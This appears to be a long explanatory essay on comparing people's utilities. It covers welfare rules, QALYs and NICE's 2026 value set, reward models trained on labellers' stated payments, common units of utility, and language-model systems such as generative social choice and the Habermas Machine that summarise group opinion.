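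In a second experiment, participants served two or three drinks in a row to the same guests. Their choices fitted the worst-off rule better when the researchers added up each guest's enjoyment over all the drinks, which suggests that people try to make up for one bad drink with a later one. The model predicted these combinations poorly. For three drinks, it got only 11% right, compared with 5% by chance. When new participants saw the combined totals, the worst-off rule was the best fit for the choices of 90% of them with two drinks and 83% with three.

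These results probably do not show that people reject adding utilities in general. The stakes were small, every number was positive, and Gates and colleagues cite earlier work in which economics students chose the largest sum far more often than other students did. The tables also put both guests' enjoyment on the same scale, so participants did not have to work out how to compare them. The experiment therefore tests which rule people apply once they can compare two people, but not whether anyone can make the comparison.

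Rescaling would have changed which drink the participants' favourite rule selects. Suppose the less happy guest in the example is the same person for every drink, so that his utilities are 3, 5, 4 and 2 and the other guest's are 4, 8, 11 and 12. With each guest's utilities rescaled from 0 to 1, the lower of the two is 0.5 for the second drink and 0.67 for the third, so the worst-off rule selects the third drink instead of the second. Rescaling removes the information that one guest enjoys every drink less than the other does, which someone trying to help the worse-off guest would want to know.

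## Money and years of healthy life as common units

Rescaling builds a unit out of each person's own preferences. The alternative is to measure everyone's preferences in an external unit, and economists usually choose money. If Ana would pay £50 to go to the coast and Ben would pay £80 to go to the mountains, the booking assistant can subtract one amount from the other. Health services similarly use years of healthy life. But it remains an open question whether a pound or a year of healthy life matters as much to Ana as to Ben.

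### Why picks can't rank two chatbots

Developers face a version of this problem even when they serve only one person, because training that improves a chatbot's answers to some prompts can worsen its answers to others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two models that differ on three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one, and model B has slightly better style on the other two. The person would pick B's answer on two of the three prompts, but if the medical correction is worth 100 and each stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, A is far better.

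They prove that no training method that uses only picks can always choose the better model:

1. Take two models that differ on two prompts, one about medicine and one asking for a poem. The first model gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better poem.
2. Consider two possible preferences over the models. Both favour the first model's medical answer and the second model's poem, but one puts more weight on medicine and favours the first model overall, while the other puts more weight on poetry and favours the second.
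3. Both preferences lead to the same pick on every prompt, so the training method receives the same data and chooses the same model.
4. That model is the wrong one under one of the two preferences.

Comparing answers across prompts raises the same problem as comparing Ana and Ben. Even gambles between two answers to the same prompt wouldn't solve it, because they would give each prompt its own cardinal scale without connecting the scales.

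The proof assumes that people always choose the answer they prefer, whereas the Bradley–Terry model infers how strongly they prefer it from how often they choose the other one. Whitfill and Slocum reply that people would reject an answer with a spelling mistake almost as reliably as one with dangerous medical advice, so the two preferences would look about equally strong. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair of answers, so this frequency can't be observed.

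### Asking what a better answer is worth

Their remedy is to ask each labeller for the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. The reward model r then minimises the squared error

sum over comparisons of (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²,

where w is what the labeller would pay to move from answer y to answer y′ on prompt x. With enough data, this recovers the correct trade-offs between prompts, provided that every extra dollar is worth the same to the labeller.

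A squared-error fit averages conflicting payments. Suppose Ana would pay $3 to have the first answer instead of the second, and Ben would pay $9 for the reverse. The best-fitting difference between the first answer's score and the second's is (3 − 9)/2 = −3, so the model scores Ben's answer higher. The fitted model therefore gives the higher score to whichever answer people would pay more for in total. If Ana and Ben had each simply picked an answer, the result would have been a tie.

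Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. Nobody had to pay the amounts they named, though they cite evidence that stated and real payments are usually not very different. Naming an amount made each judgement take 6% to 10% longer.

The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train one model on the picks and another on the payments. The second model's squared error in predicting held-out payments was 56% lower than the first model's. This confirms that a model can learn something from the payments, but the comparison favours the second model because only it had trained on them.

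A smaller experiment is more informative. Labellers judged the answers of two models that differed on three prompts, then said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 cases, training on payments favoured the labeller's preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for picks. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, and in those the figures were 92% and 33%. (They add up to more than 100% because either model counted as correct when the labeller had no preference.)

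This experiment checks the numbers against people's own judgements of what matters more, which few of the tests so far have done. However, it compares prompts for the same labeller rather than comparing different labellers. Whitfill and Slocum say they piloted several designs and expanded this one after promising results, so the difference may be somewhat too large.

They then trained a full chatbot each way and measured how often it favoured the preferred answer on held-out comparisons.

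| Comparisons counted | Trained on picks | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| All, equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| All, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Only those that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Only those that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

We would expect the near-tie in the first row if payments redirect effort towards important prompts without making the model better overall. But both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they depend heavily on how tightly training keeps the model to its starting point. With a weaker limit on drift, the payment-trained model reached 65%, and with a stronger one it fell to 34%. At all three settings, it kept its advantage on comparisons weighted by payment.

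### A pound means more to a poor person

Whitfill and Slocum treat the reward function as the developer's own preference, which the labellers help to estimate, so they aren't trying to compare people. To put the labellers on the same scale, they divide each person's payments by the standard deviation of that person's payments.

If Ana offers $1 and $3 for two improvements and Ben offers $10 and $30, dividing each person's offers by their spread turns both pairs into 1 and 3, whether Ben has more money or cares more about good answers. Whitfill and Slocum justify this division with a theorem that multiplying all rewards by a constant changes nothing, but the theorem applies to one constant for the whole reward function, not a different one for each labeller. The method therefore compares labellers in units of the spread of each one's offers, as in the equal-variance rule, rather than in dollars.

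Leaving the dollars alone would cause a different problem. Suppose a person's utility rises with the logarithm of their wealth, so that 10% more money is equally good for everyone. Ana has £1,000, Ben has £10,000, and each would gain 0.1 points of utility from going to their favourite place. Ana would pay any amount w up to the point where

ln(1,000) − ln(1,000 − w) = 0.1,

which is about £95. The same calculation for Ben gives about £952. A system that adds up pounds will book the mountains by ten to one, even though Ana and Ben have the same amount at stake. An extra pound adds about 1/1,000 to Ana's utility and 1/10,000 to Ben's.

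Treating every dollar as worth the same is fairly harmless when one labeller is thinking about a few dollars, but it gives the rich more influence over every shared decision when people have different incomes.

### Trading years of life for health

Health economists ask people how many years of life they would give up, rather than how much money. Everyone starts with the same hypothetical number of years, so a rich person can't offer more than a poor one.

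In the EQ-5D-5L questionnaire, patients rate their problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Each has five levels of severity, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible health states. To value a state, an interviewer asks a member of the public to imagine living in it for ten years and then dying, and offers a shorter life in full health instead. The interviewer adjusts the shorter life until the person no longer minds which they get. If Ben is indifferent between ten years with severe pain and six healthy years, severe pain has a value of 6/10 = 0.6 for him, on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

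Some states seem worse than being dead, so people would prefer even a short healthy life to living in them. For these, the interviewer puts ten healthy years before the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years alone would be just as good. If Ben says four, the value is (4 − 10)/10 = −0.6. The composite time trade-off uses both versions in one interview.

Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, used this method to value 102 health states and fitted a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The resulting value set gives one number for every possible set of answers to the questionnaire. Value sets pool many people's answers because each interview provides little information. Schneider (2024), in *Exploring health preference heterogeneity in the UK*, cites an estimate that a standard model with 20 coefficients needs about 1,000 respondents.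 Each coefficient is the deduction for one of the four levels of difficulty in one of the five areas.

Researchers can't check a value set against the true values, because no independent record of them exists. They can check that the sample is representative, that respondents understood the task, and that worse states get lower values. An earlier value set for England, published in *Valuing health-related quality of life* (Devlin, Shah and colleagues, 2017), did give worse states lower values, but other concerns led NICE, which advises the NHS in England on which treatments to fund, not to adopt it.

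### From health states to a decision about a treatment

A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by the value of the person's health during it. Suppose one treatment raises a patient's health from 0.5 to 0.7 for ten years. It gains 10 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 2 QALYs. Another treatment gives a patient whose health is at 0.5 four more years of life, which gains 4 × 0.5 = 2 QALYs. If each costs £60,000 more than existing care, each costs £30,000 per QALY. (NICE also discounts benefits in later years, which this calculation leaves out.)

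NICE (2026) now compares such figures with a standard threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The increase followed a decision by ministers, who have a limited power to set the threshold under regulations that the UK government (2026) brought into force in March. The threshold also depends on who gets the healthy years, and for people with ultra-rare diseases NICE can use £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

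According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, NICE has required a new UK value set for standard analyses of adult treatments since 27 August 2026. It comes from a representative sample of 1,200 adults and replaces one based on interviews in the 1990s. The new set gives more weight to anxiety and depression and to usual activities than the old one.

The worst health state has hardly moved, from −0.59 to −0.57. But OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, from a health economics research organisation, reports that the new values are higher on average and closer together. The effect on our two treatments might look like this, with invented values:

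| Treatment costing £60,000 | Old values | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Better health for ten years | 0.5 to 0.7: 2 QALYs at £30,000 each | 0.6 to 0.725: 1.25 QALYs at £48,000 each |
| Four more years of life | 0.5 throughout: 2 QALYs at £30,000 each | 0.6 throughout: 2.4 QALYs at £25,000 each |

The treatments' effects haven't changed, but the first one's cost per QALY now exceeds the standard threshold. The size of the change is realistic. In an analysis that NICE commissioned, the cost per QALY rose by an average of 59% for treatments that don't affect how long people live. Writing for the drug industry's trade body, Lamb (2026) warns in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* that patients could lose access to some of these medicines, while treatments that extend life tend to look better value.

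### What averaging over the public removes

Suppose Ben, a keen climber, would value life with serious walking problems at 0.4, while Ana, who writes at home, would value it at 0.9. If the public average is 0.65, a cure counts as a gain of 0.35 QALYs a year for each of them. Their own valuations would put the gain at 0.6 for Ben and 0.1 for Ana.

A value set therefore compares people by their health and leaves out how much the same illness matters to each of them. It may badly mispredict which treatments Ana would choose for herself. A public health service might still prefer it, since many people think it unfair to give Ben priority for a knee operation because he likes climbing.

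Using each person's own answers would still require an assumption, because the time trade-off sets the gap between being dead and full health at 1 for everyone. A healthy year counts as 1 both for someone who loves life and for someone who is indifferent to it. This resembles rescaling each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1, but the endpoints are the same two states for everyone and don't depend on which other options are available.

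A more serious objection from people with disabilities is that QALYs count extra years of their lives for less. Four extra years are worth 4 QALYs for someone in full health but only 2 for someone whose health is rated 0.5 because of a disability. If a health service could save only one of them and followed QALYs strictly, it would save the person without the disability. That rating also comes mostly from people who have never lived with the disability and are imagining what it would be like.

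Defenders of QALYs can reply that if life with the disability counted as 1, curing it would gain nothing, and the health service would have no reason to pay for treatment. The same number has to determine both how much a person gains from living longer and how much they gain from better health. In our illustration, the new values raise the patient's starting health from 0.5 to 0.6, which makes extending their life count for more but reduces how much they can gain from better health.

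NICE accepts that some people with chronic and disabling conditions could lose out under the new values because their treatments may become less cost-effective. It replies that the values let it estimate health benefits more accurately and apply the same method to every condition. That is a good reason to replace the values from the 1990s, but it doesn't answer the objection that the public's average opinion is the wrong basis for deciding how much a disabled person gains from another year of life.

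### A transfer that adds the same amount for everyone

Money and healthy years both work as units only if some change raises everyone's utility by the same amount. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, turn this into a general definition. They start with a transfer φ, a rule that says how to add t units of something to any state of affairs x. Adding nothing must change nothing, and adding two units and then three must have the same result as adding five. The transfer is a common unit if, for every person s and every feasible t,

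uₛ(φₜ(x)) = uₛ(x) + t.

The first example has two goods, and each person's utility is the amount of the first plus some function of the second. Suppose the goods are bottles of wine and loaves of bread, Ana's utility is wine + 4√bread, and Ben's is wine + 2√bread. Another bottle always adds 1 to either person's utility, so wine is a common unit. If each has one loaf, three more would add 4 to Ana's utility or 2 to Ben's. A planner who must give all three loaves to one of them should therefore choose Ana.

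QALYs fit this definition too, since another year in full health adds 1 to anyone's total. Money fits it if every pound is worth the same to everyone, but not in the example where Ana has £1,000 and Ben has £10,000.

A common unit can exist only if there is always some change that everyone wants. If the booking assistant can offer only the coast, the mountains, or a lottery between them, whatever helps Ana hurts Ben, so they have no common unit. Offering both of them a discount could provide one. Caradonna and Raines prove that, for smooth utilities that meet a technical condition, a common unit exists exactly when every state allows some small change that raises everyone's utility at the same rate.

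This test rejects some sets of numbers. If Ana and Ben have identical preferences but Ben's utilities are twice as large, the numbers fail because every change affects his utility twice as much as hers. But when their preferences differ, the doubled numbers can pass. Doubling Ben's utility for wine and bread gives 2 × wine + 4√bread. A bottle of wine no longer adds the same amount to both utilities, but both now include 4√bread, so we can use bread as the unit instead. One unit is then about 0.56 of a loaf for someone who has one loaf and 1.06 loaves for someone who has four. This transfer is legitimate because the amount depends only on how much bread the person already has.

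| Gift | Ana's gain, either unit | Ben's gain, wine unit | Ben's gain, bread unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bottle | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Three loaves, starting from one | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If wine is the unit, the three loaves should go to Ana. If bread is the unit, it doesn't matter who gets the loaves, but a spare bottle of wine should go to Ben. Ana and Ben make the same choices in both cases. Caradonna and Raines say that choosing between units requires further economic or moral considerations, and they don't claim that any of the units measures what people feel. Their test can show that a set of utilities has no common unit, but not which unit is right when there are several.

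### Three familiar rules as three choices of unit

Caradonna and Raines prove that, once the planner has a common unit, the largest-sum rule follows from Arrow's conditions, equal treatment of everyone, and using only the comparisons that the unit supports. Several well-known rules can therefore be seen as sums in different units.

Harsanyi's rule adds people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, possibly with different weights. Relative utilitarianism rescales each person's utilities to range from 0 to 1 before adding them. Nash welfare multiplies people's gains above the worst outcome.

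Suppose the possible prizes are £0, £50 and £100. Ana is indifferent between £50 and a 90% chance of £100, while Ben is indifferent between £50 and a 20% chance of £100. A planner can give them £50 each, or toss a single coin and give them each £100 on heads and nothing on tails. If each person's utility is 0 for £0 and 1 for £100, Ana's utilities are 0.9 for the £50 and 0.5 for the coin toss, and Ben's are 0.2 and 0.5.

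| What the common unit adds for everyone | Resulting rule | £50 each | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moved from £0 to £100 | Relative utilitarianism | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Probability moved from £0 to £50 | Harsanyi's weighted sum | 2.00 | 3.06 |
| Probability moved from £50 to £100 | Harsanyi's weighted sum | 9.25 | 5.63 |
| Chance of each prize above £0 multiplied by the same factor | Nash welfare | 0.18 | 0.25 |

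To get the weighted sums, we divide each person's utilities by what they gain when probability moves from £0 to £50, which is 0.9 for Ana and 0.2 for Ben. The £50 then counts as 1 for each of them, for a total of 2. The coin toss counts as 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 for Ana and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for Ben, for a total of 3.06.

The last row works because multiplying the chances of all the better prizes by some factor multiplies everyone's expected utility by that factor. This adds the same amount to the logarithm of everyone's utility, and adding the logarithms gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities.

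If attitudes to risk vary enough within a group, the only possible units are these and mixtures of them. The theorem therefore rules out most ways of transforming people's utilities before adding them, such as squaring them. It still leaves a choice that determines whether Ana and Ben get £50 each or a coin toss.

### When sums of money have no common unit

Economists often measure a household's welfare by the amount of money it would need, at fixed reference prices, to be as well off as it is now. Caradonna and Raines warn that the sum of these amounts across households may have no common unit, even though each amount is in pounds.

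In the example, three households buy two goods, and the government can raise the same small amount of revenue by taxing either good. The table compares the losses from each tax in two units. The first is a valid common unit for these households, based on increasing everything a household consumes by the same percentage. The second is money at reference prices.

| Household | Wealth | Share spent on first good | Loss in common unit: tax on first good / second good | Loss in money: tax on first good / second good |
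|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20% | 0.09 / 0.47 | 0.10 / 0.52 |
| Second | 1 | 50% | 0.22 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.39 |
| Third | 2 | 80% | 0.35 / 0.12 | 1.16 / 0.39 |
| Total | | | 0.65 / 0.88 | 1.55 / 1.31 |

Taxing the first good does less harm than taxing the second when harm is measured in the common unit, but more when it is measured in money. The rankings differ mainly because the third household is the richest and spends most of its budget on the first good. It bears three quarters of the total money loss from taxing that good. In the common unit, an extra pound adds 1/wealth to a household's utility, so a pound counts half as much for this household as for the others.

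The money measures fail the test for a common unit. When a household has one unit of each good, small changes in the goods do not affect the combination of six times the first household's measure, minus nine times the second's, plus four times the third's. But a transfer that added 1 to all three measures would change this combination by 6 − 9 + 4 = 1, so no such transfer exists.

The percentage unit also involves a value judgment, because it counts a 10% rise in consumption as equally good for a rich household and a poor one. Someone who thinks the poor household gains more would have to argue for a different unit.

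## A language model that predicts what each person would say

A system can describe a person in ordinary text, such as an interview, survey answers or a few paragraphs of opinion, and have a language model predict how that person would respond to something new. If Ben has written that he hates crowds and likes to walk before breakfast, the model can predict what he would think of a farmhouse that opened last week. Prices and years of life, by contrast, only cover options that someone has asked people to value. Ben can also read his record and correct it, which he couldn't do with a numerical profile.

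The text has no scale, so how Ana and Ben can be compared depends on what the model predicts from it. It might predict a rating, a ranking or an answer to a survey question.

### Writing statements that represent a group

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, used this format to summarise public opinion. People write freely about a question, and the system produces a slate, which is a short list of new statements meant to represent all the participants. An ordinary election couldn't do this, because the candidates are all the statements anyone could write, and there are too many to list on a ballot.

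The method relies on two kinds of query, which a language model answers:

- A discriminative query takes a person and a statement, and returns the rating that the person would give the statement.
- A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest rating among those people is as high as possible.

For example, suppose two statements must represent four people, so each represents two and r is 2. A bland compromise that all four rate 3 out of 6 has a second-highest rating of 3. A sharper statement that Ana and Ben rate 6 and 5 has a second-highest rating of 5, so the query returns the sharper statement, however much the other two people dislike it. Those two get their own statement in the next round.

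For n people and k statements, the algorithm requests the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating is greatest, matches it to the n/k people who would rate it highest, and repeats with the remaining people.

This guarantees a condition called balanced justified representation. A slate violates the condition if there is a group of at least n/k people, a statement α and a rating θ such that everyone in the group would rate α at least θ but rates their own matched statement less than θ. With n = 100 people and k = 5 statements, such a group must have at least 20 people.

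To see why the algorithm never causes a violation, suppose there were such a group, and consider the first member to get a statement. The whole group was still waiting at the start of that round, so α was available, and at least n/k people would have rated it θ or higher. The algorithm therefore found a statement that n/k people rate at least θ, and matched it to the people who rate it highest. So that first member rates their own statement at least θ, which contradicts the assumption.

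The proof assumes perfect answers to the queries. In practice, GPT-4o, the language model in the current system, was good at writing a statement for a given group but bad at identifying which people could agree on one. Fish and colleagues therefore find the groups with standard clustering methods, generate several candidate statements and use discriminative queries to choose among them.

If there are too many people, a prompt describing all of them won't fit in a language model's context window. If each generative query can cover only an eighth of the population, the number of queries needed can grow exponentially with the number of people. In the worst case, every sample has some statement that its members like and nobody else does, so the queries keep returning statements with little wider support. Real opinions are probably more orderly. If they vary along a few dimensions, such as from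 religious to secular, random samples of a fixed size are enough, however large the population.

### How well the predictions matched people's ratings

In November 2023, 100 US residents wrote about how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and the system turned their answers into five statements. Another 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people to each statement. Of these 100 people, 75 said their statement captured their opinion "perfectly" and 18 said "mostly".

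A later pilot on abortion added a comparison slate and a more demanding scale. The scale has seven labels, numbered from 0 to 6. The lowest three are "very poorly", "poorly" and "moderately", the middle one is "well", and the highest three are "very well", "excellently" and "exceptionally".

| Ratings by 100 new participants | Algorithm's slate | Comparison slate |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the matched statement | 5.31 | 5.15 |
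| "Excellently" or "exceptionally" | 84 | 78 |
| Worse than "well" | 1 | 3 |
| Largest group with a complaint (20 would be a violation) | 5 | 9 |

The high ratings come partly from the matching, which the researchers did after seeing the ratings. The average rating across all ten statements was only 2.74. Any slate with a good spread of opinions would probably do well on this test, and the algorithm's advantage over the comparison slate is small. The group sizes also reflect only complaints about statements on the other slate, not about every statement someone could write.

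The researchers also tested the discriminative query directly. GPT-4o read a participant's written answers, their ratings of four example statements, and their reasons for those ratings, then predicted their rating of a fifth statement. Across 500 predictions, the average error was 0.93 points. When two ratings differed, the predictions put them in the right order 86.7% of the time.

That figure covers comparisons both within a person and between people. The model correctly ordered two statements rated by the same participant 87.4% of the time. For two participants rating the same statement, it usually predicted which of them would choose the higher label, with an accuracy of 83.3%. Few tests of preference models include this comparison between people, but the result doesn't show whether the person who chose the higher label felt better represented.

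### Does "exceptionally" mean the same to everyone?

A shared label provides a common level only if people who feel equally well represented choose the same label. The algorithm relies on this when it finds the r-th highest rating, matches people to a statement, and applies one threshold θ to a whole group. It doesn't need a common unit, so the particular numbers assigned to the seven labels don't matter. But the average of 5.31 is meaningful only if the steps between labels are equally large.

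Suppose one statement has to represent both Ana and Ben, so the algorithm looks for the highest minimum rating.

| | Ana | Ben | Lower rating | Ben, if he labels strictly | Lower rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's favourite | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ana's favourite | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Ana's favourite wins if Ben uses the labels as she does, but his own wins if he marks everything two labels lower, even though his feelings haven't changed. He might mark lower because he is sparing with praise, or because he has worked out that it helps his favourite win.

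Dropping the threshold would avoid the problem. A large enough group would then have a complaint whenever all its members prefer some other statement to their own, and checking this requires only each person's own ranking of the statements. However, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) point out in *Generative Social Choice*, the successor to the 2023 paper, that some populations have no slate that would satisfy every such group.

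The threshold makes a fair slate possible by ruling out some complaints. If switching to another statement would take Ana from "poorly" to "moderately" and Ben from "excellently" to "exceptionally", both would prefer to switch. But the two have no complaint, because there is no label that both currently fall short of and both would reach by switching. If Ben had described the same feelings as "poorly" and "moderately", they would have a complaint.

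### Correcting for how people use a scale

People seem to divide up quality differently. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight participants rated clips of simulated robots moving and chose how many rating classes to use. They used between 4 and 12, and some put only a single clip in one of their classes. This shows that one person's third-best class may have little to do with another's. But because there were so few participants, and each was free to make up a scale, it doesn't show how much people would differ on seven fixed labels.

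This did no harm in the experiment, because Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant and used only the order of the classes. Their method takes one clip from each class and adjusts the model until its scores rank the clips as the participant did. Robots trained this way learned faster than those trained with a method that assigns each class a fixed range of scores. But we can't tell from the resulting models whether one participant's "good" is better than another's.

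Survey researchers have a partial remedy called anchoring vignettes. Everyone rates their own situation and the same short description of a fictional person, which shows how each of them uses the labels. In a 2004 example, Gary King and colleagues found that respondents in China reported having more say in government than respondents in Mexico did, but correcting the answers with vignettes reversed the order.

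For the abortion survey, a vignette might describe Maria, who wants abortion to be legal for the first 12 weeks of pregnancy. Respondents would then rate how well a statement proposing 15 weeks captures her view. If Ana answers "very well" and Ben answers "moderately", Ben's "moderately" corresponds to Ana's "very well". In our table, this mapping would restore Ben's rating of Ana's favourite to 4. Further vignettes could map the other labels.

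The correction assumes that Ana and Ben understand Maria's situation in the same way, and that each applies the same standards to her as to themselves. The second assumption could easily fail if Ben is stricter about statements meant to represent him. A vignette would still be better than rescaling each person's ratings to the same average, because rescaling would erase the difference between someone who is poorly represented and someone who is hard to please.

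A more accurate language model wouldn't remove the need for this. Fish and colleagues include a participant's other ratings in the prompt partly so the model can infer how they use the scale. If Ben labels strictly, an accurate prediction of his rating will be strict too.

### What prediction errors do to the guarantee

Boehmer and colleagues extend the guarantee to imperfect queries. If no predicted rating is off by more than β and the generative query works perfectly, the guarantee weakens by 2β, because the predictions could understate a group's ratings of α by β and overstate its members' ratings of their own statements by β. No algorithm can do better with queries this inaccurate.

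Suppose the members of a large enough group would all give some statement 5. If β is one label, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 3 or higher. If β is three labels on a scale from 0 to 6, it guarantees nothing. The theorem depends on the largest error, so GPT-4o's average error of 0.93 in the earlier test doesn't show that the guarantee would be strong.

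The new version also limits the slate's total word count instead of the number of statements. Suppose nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one statement for each side, both the same length, would misrepresent the group, so the new condition gives the majority nine tenths of the words.

The researchers tried the method on three sets of 80 drug reviews, and on comments from 41 people about improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with simpler ways of using GPT-4o.

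| Average predicted rating, from 1 to 6 | Birth control, all ratings equally common | Birth control, extreme and middle ratings | Obesity drug | Bowling Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New algorithm | 3.42 | 3.87 | 3.39 | 3.54 |
| One statement for each cluster of similar people | 3.14 | 3.28 | 3.02 | 2.79 |
| One prompt with everyone's text | 2.76 | 3.10 | 2.75 | 3.06 |
| One prompt with only the topic | 2.58 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 2.54 |

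The people who wrote these texts did not rate the slates. GPT-4o also supplied the scores, using a different and more expensive prompt that told it to reason step by step. Boehmer and colleagues report that the scores from this prompt correlated only weakly with those from the prompt used to build the slates. Both prompts were meant to estimate the same ratings, so at least one must be inaccurate. The table shows that the algorithm produces slates that GPT-4o scores highly, which is much weaker evidence than the ratings in the two pilots.

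For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest that participants vote on one another's statements as well as on the slate, and that the organisers adopt the slate only if the votes reveal no violation. This safeguard would also offer some protection against participants who write text to manipulate the language model.

### The Habermas Machine: predicted rankings and a vote

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system designed to write one statement that a small group can endorse, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The system avoids comparing ratings between people.

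Each participant privately writes a short opinion. One language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions, and another predicts how much each participant would agree with each candidate. The system converts each person's predicted scores into a ranking, so, as in WeBuildAI, larger scores don't give anyone more influence. A voting rule then combines the rankings.

One suitable rule is the Schulze method. It counts how many people prefer each statement to every other statement, then finds chains of majority wins, in which A beats B, B beats C, and so on. A chain is as strong as its narrowest win, and A finishes ahead of C if the strongest chain from A to C is stronger than any chain from C to A. This settles most cycles. Near-copies of a statement also don't split its support, which matters when a language model has written all the candidates.

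The participants then rank the leading candidates themselves, so their votes can correct the predictions. They write criticisms of the winner, and the system produces revised statements for another vote.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, usually in groups of five.

| Experiment | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's statement against a human mediator's | 439 in 75 groups | Participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time |
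| Revised statement against the first one | 1,692 in 349 groups | Participants preferred the revision 64% to 68% of the time |
| Rating one another's opinions without a mediator | 372 in 75 groups | No change in agreement within groups |
| Online citizens' assembly, representative of the UK | 200 | Agreement rose about as much as in the main experiments |

The human mediators had training and a financial incentive, but they weren't professionals. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. In the main experiments, the gap between the majority's and the minority's share of a group grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

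*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, an essay on the system, explains the choice of a voting rule. An earlier version of the system, from 2022, combined predicted ratings using formulas such as the sum or the rating of the least satisfied person. These formulas assume that the strength of one person's preference can be compared with another's, which the essay calls questionable, and they may reward people who exaggerate.

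Like any vote on rankings, this ignores how strongly people feel. The written criticisms may partly make up for that by letting a minority explain what it can't accept. Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numerical representations to estimate how much weight each statement gave to the minority's position. The minority averaged 29% of a group, and its position had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. But the researchers didn't measure how much was at stake for anyone, so the extra weight might reflect who objected most rather than who had most to lose.

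A system could instead give a language model Ana's and Ben's texts and ask whether Ana or Ben would lose more. The model's answer would compare the two people directly, without ratings or a common unit. A fair test would compare the model's answers with those of people who know both Ana and Ben, and check whether rewriting Ben's text more eloquently changes its answer. The essay raises a similar worry about the Habermas Machine, which may predict preferences less accurately for people who struggle to express their views or who write in non-standard English.

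### Simulated individuals and their baselines

To compare people, the model must be able to tell them apart. In the best-known attempt to simulate particular people, Joon Sung Park and colleagues in 2024 gave a language model transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and had it answer surveys as each of them. On the General Social Survey, a long-running US questionnaire, the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, about 68% of the predictions would be right, rather than 85%.

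*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares such simulations, often called digital twins, with cheaper ways of predicting the same answers.

| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Detailed data about the person | 0.748 |
| Only demographic data | 0.746 |
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 |

The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant. Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the predicted and real answers, as a share of the scale. If real answers were spread evenly from 0 to 1, always predicting 0.5 would be off by 0.25 on average and would score 0.75. A model could therefore score 0.748 without distinguishing one person from another at all.

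Correlation is more relevant to comparing Ana with Ben, because it measures whether people who gave higher answers also have twins that gave higher answers. It averaged 0.197, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the variation between people. That correlation was higher than with demographic data alone, but if the answers roughly followed a bell curve, the twins would put two people in the right order only about 56% of the time. The twins' answers also varied less than people's real answers, so a system relying on them would tend to understate how much Ana and Ben differ.

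The corresponding figure in the abortion survey was 83.3%. The gap probably comes mostly from how relevant the stored text was to the question. The abortion survey's participants had written at length about the issue on which GPT-4o predicted their ratings, while the digital twins had to answer kinds of questions that their data didn't cover. A page about how Ben likes to spend his holidays may be enough to predict what he would think of the farmhouse, but it is unlikely to show whether he would give up more than Ana would to avoid a noisy flat.

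## Values written as reasons: the moral graph

The systems in the last section could take a whole page about Ben as input, but they turned it into a predicted rating or ranking. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that numbers like these lose information even about one person. They leave out why the person prefers an option, and a single score can't record that two options are incomparable, meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good.

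### Two careers and a pay rise

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007) introduces the idea with a choice between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher. Suppose Ana faces this choice and, after careful thought, prefers neither. The law firm then offers her another £500 a year. She prefers the better-paid law job to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to philosophy. If law and philosophy had been exactly equal, even a small pay rise would have made her prefer law, so they weren't equal.

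No single score per career can fit these attitudes. Philosophy would need the same score as each law job, so the two law jobs would have the same score. But Ana prefers one to the other.

Preference data usually don't show when two options are incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that people comparing answers for AI training normally have to pick one and can't say that the two are incomparable. If Ana had to choose, she might pick philosophy over each law job half the time, which would look like two ties. The heart transplant survey allowed "too close to call", but that answer covers both ties and incomparable options.

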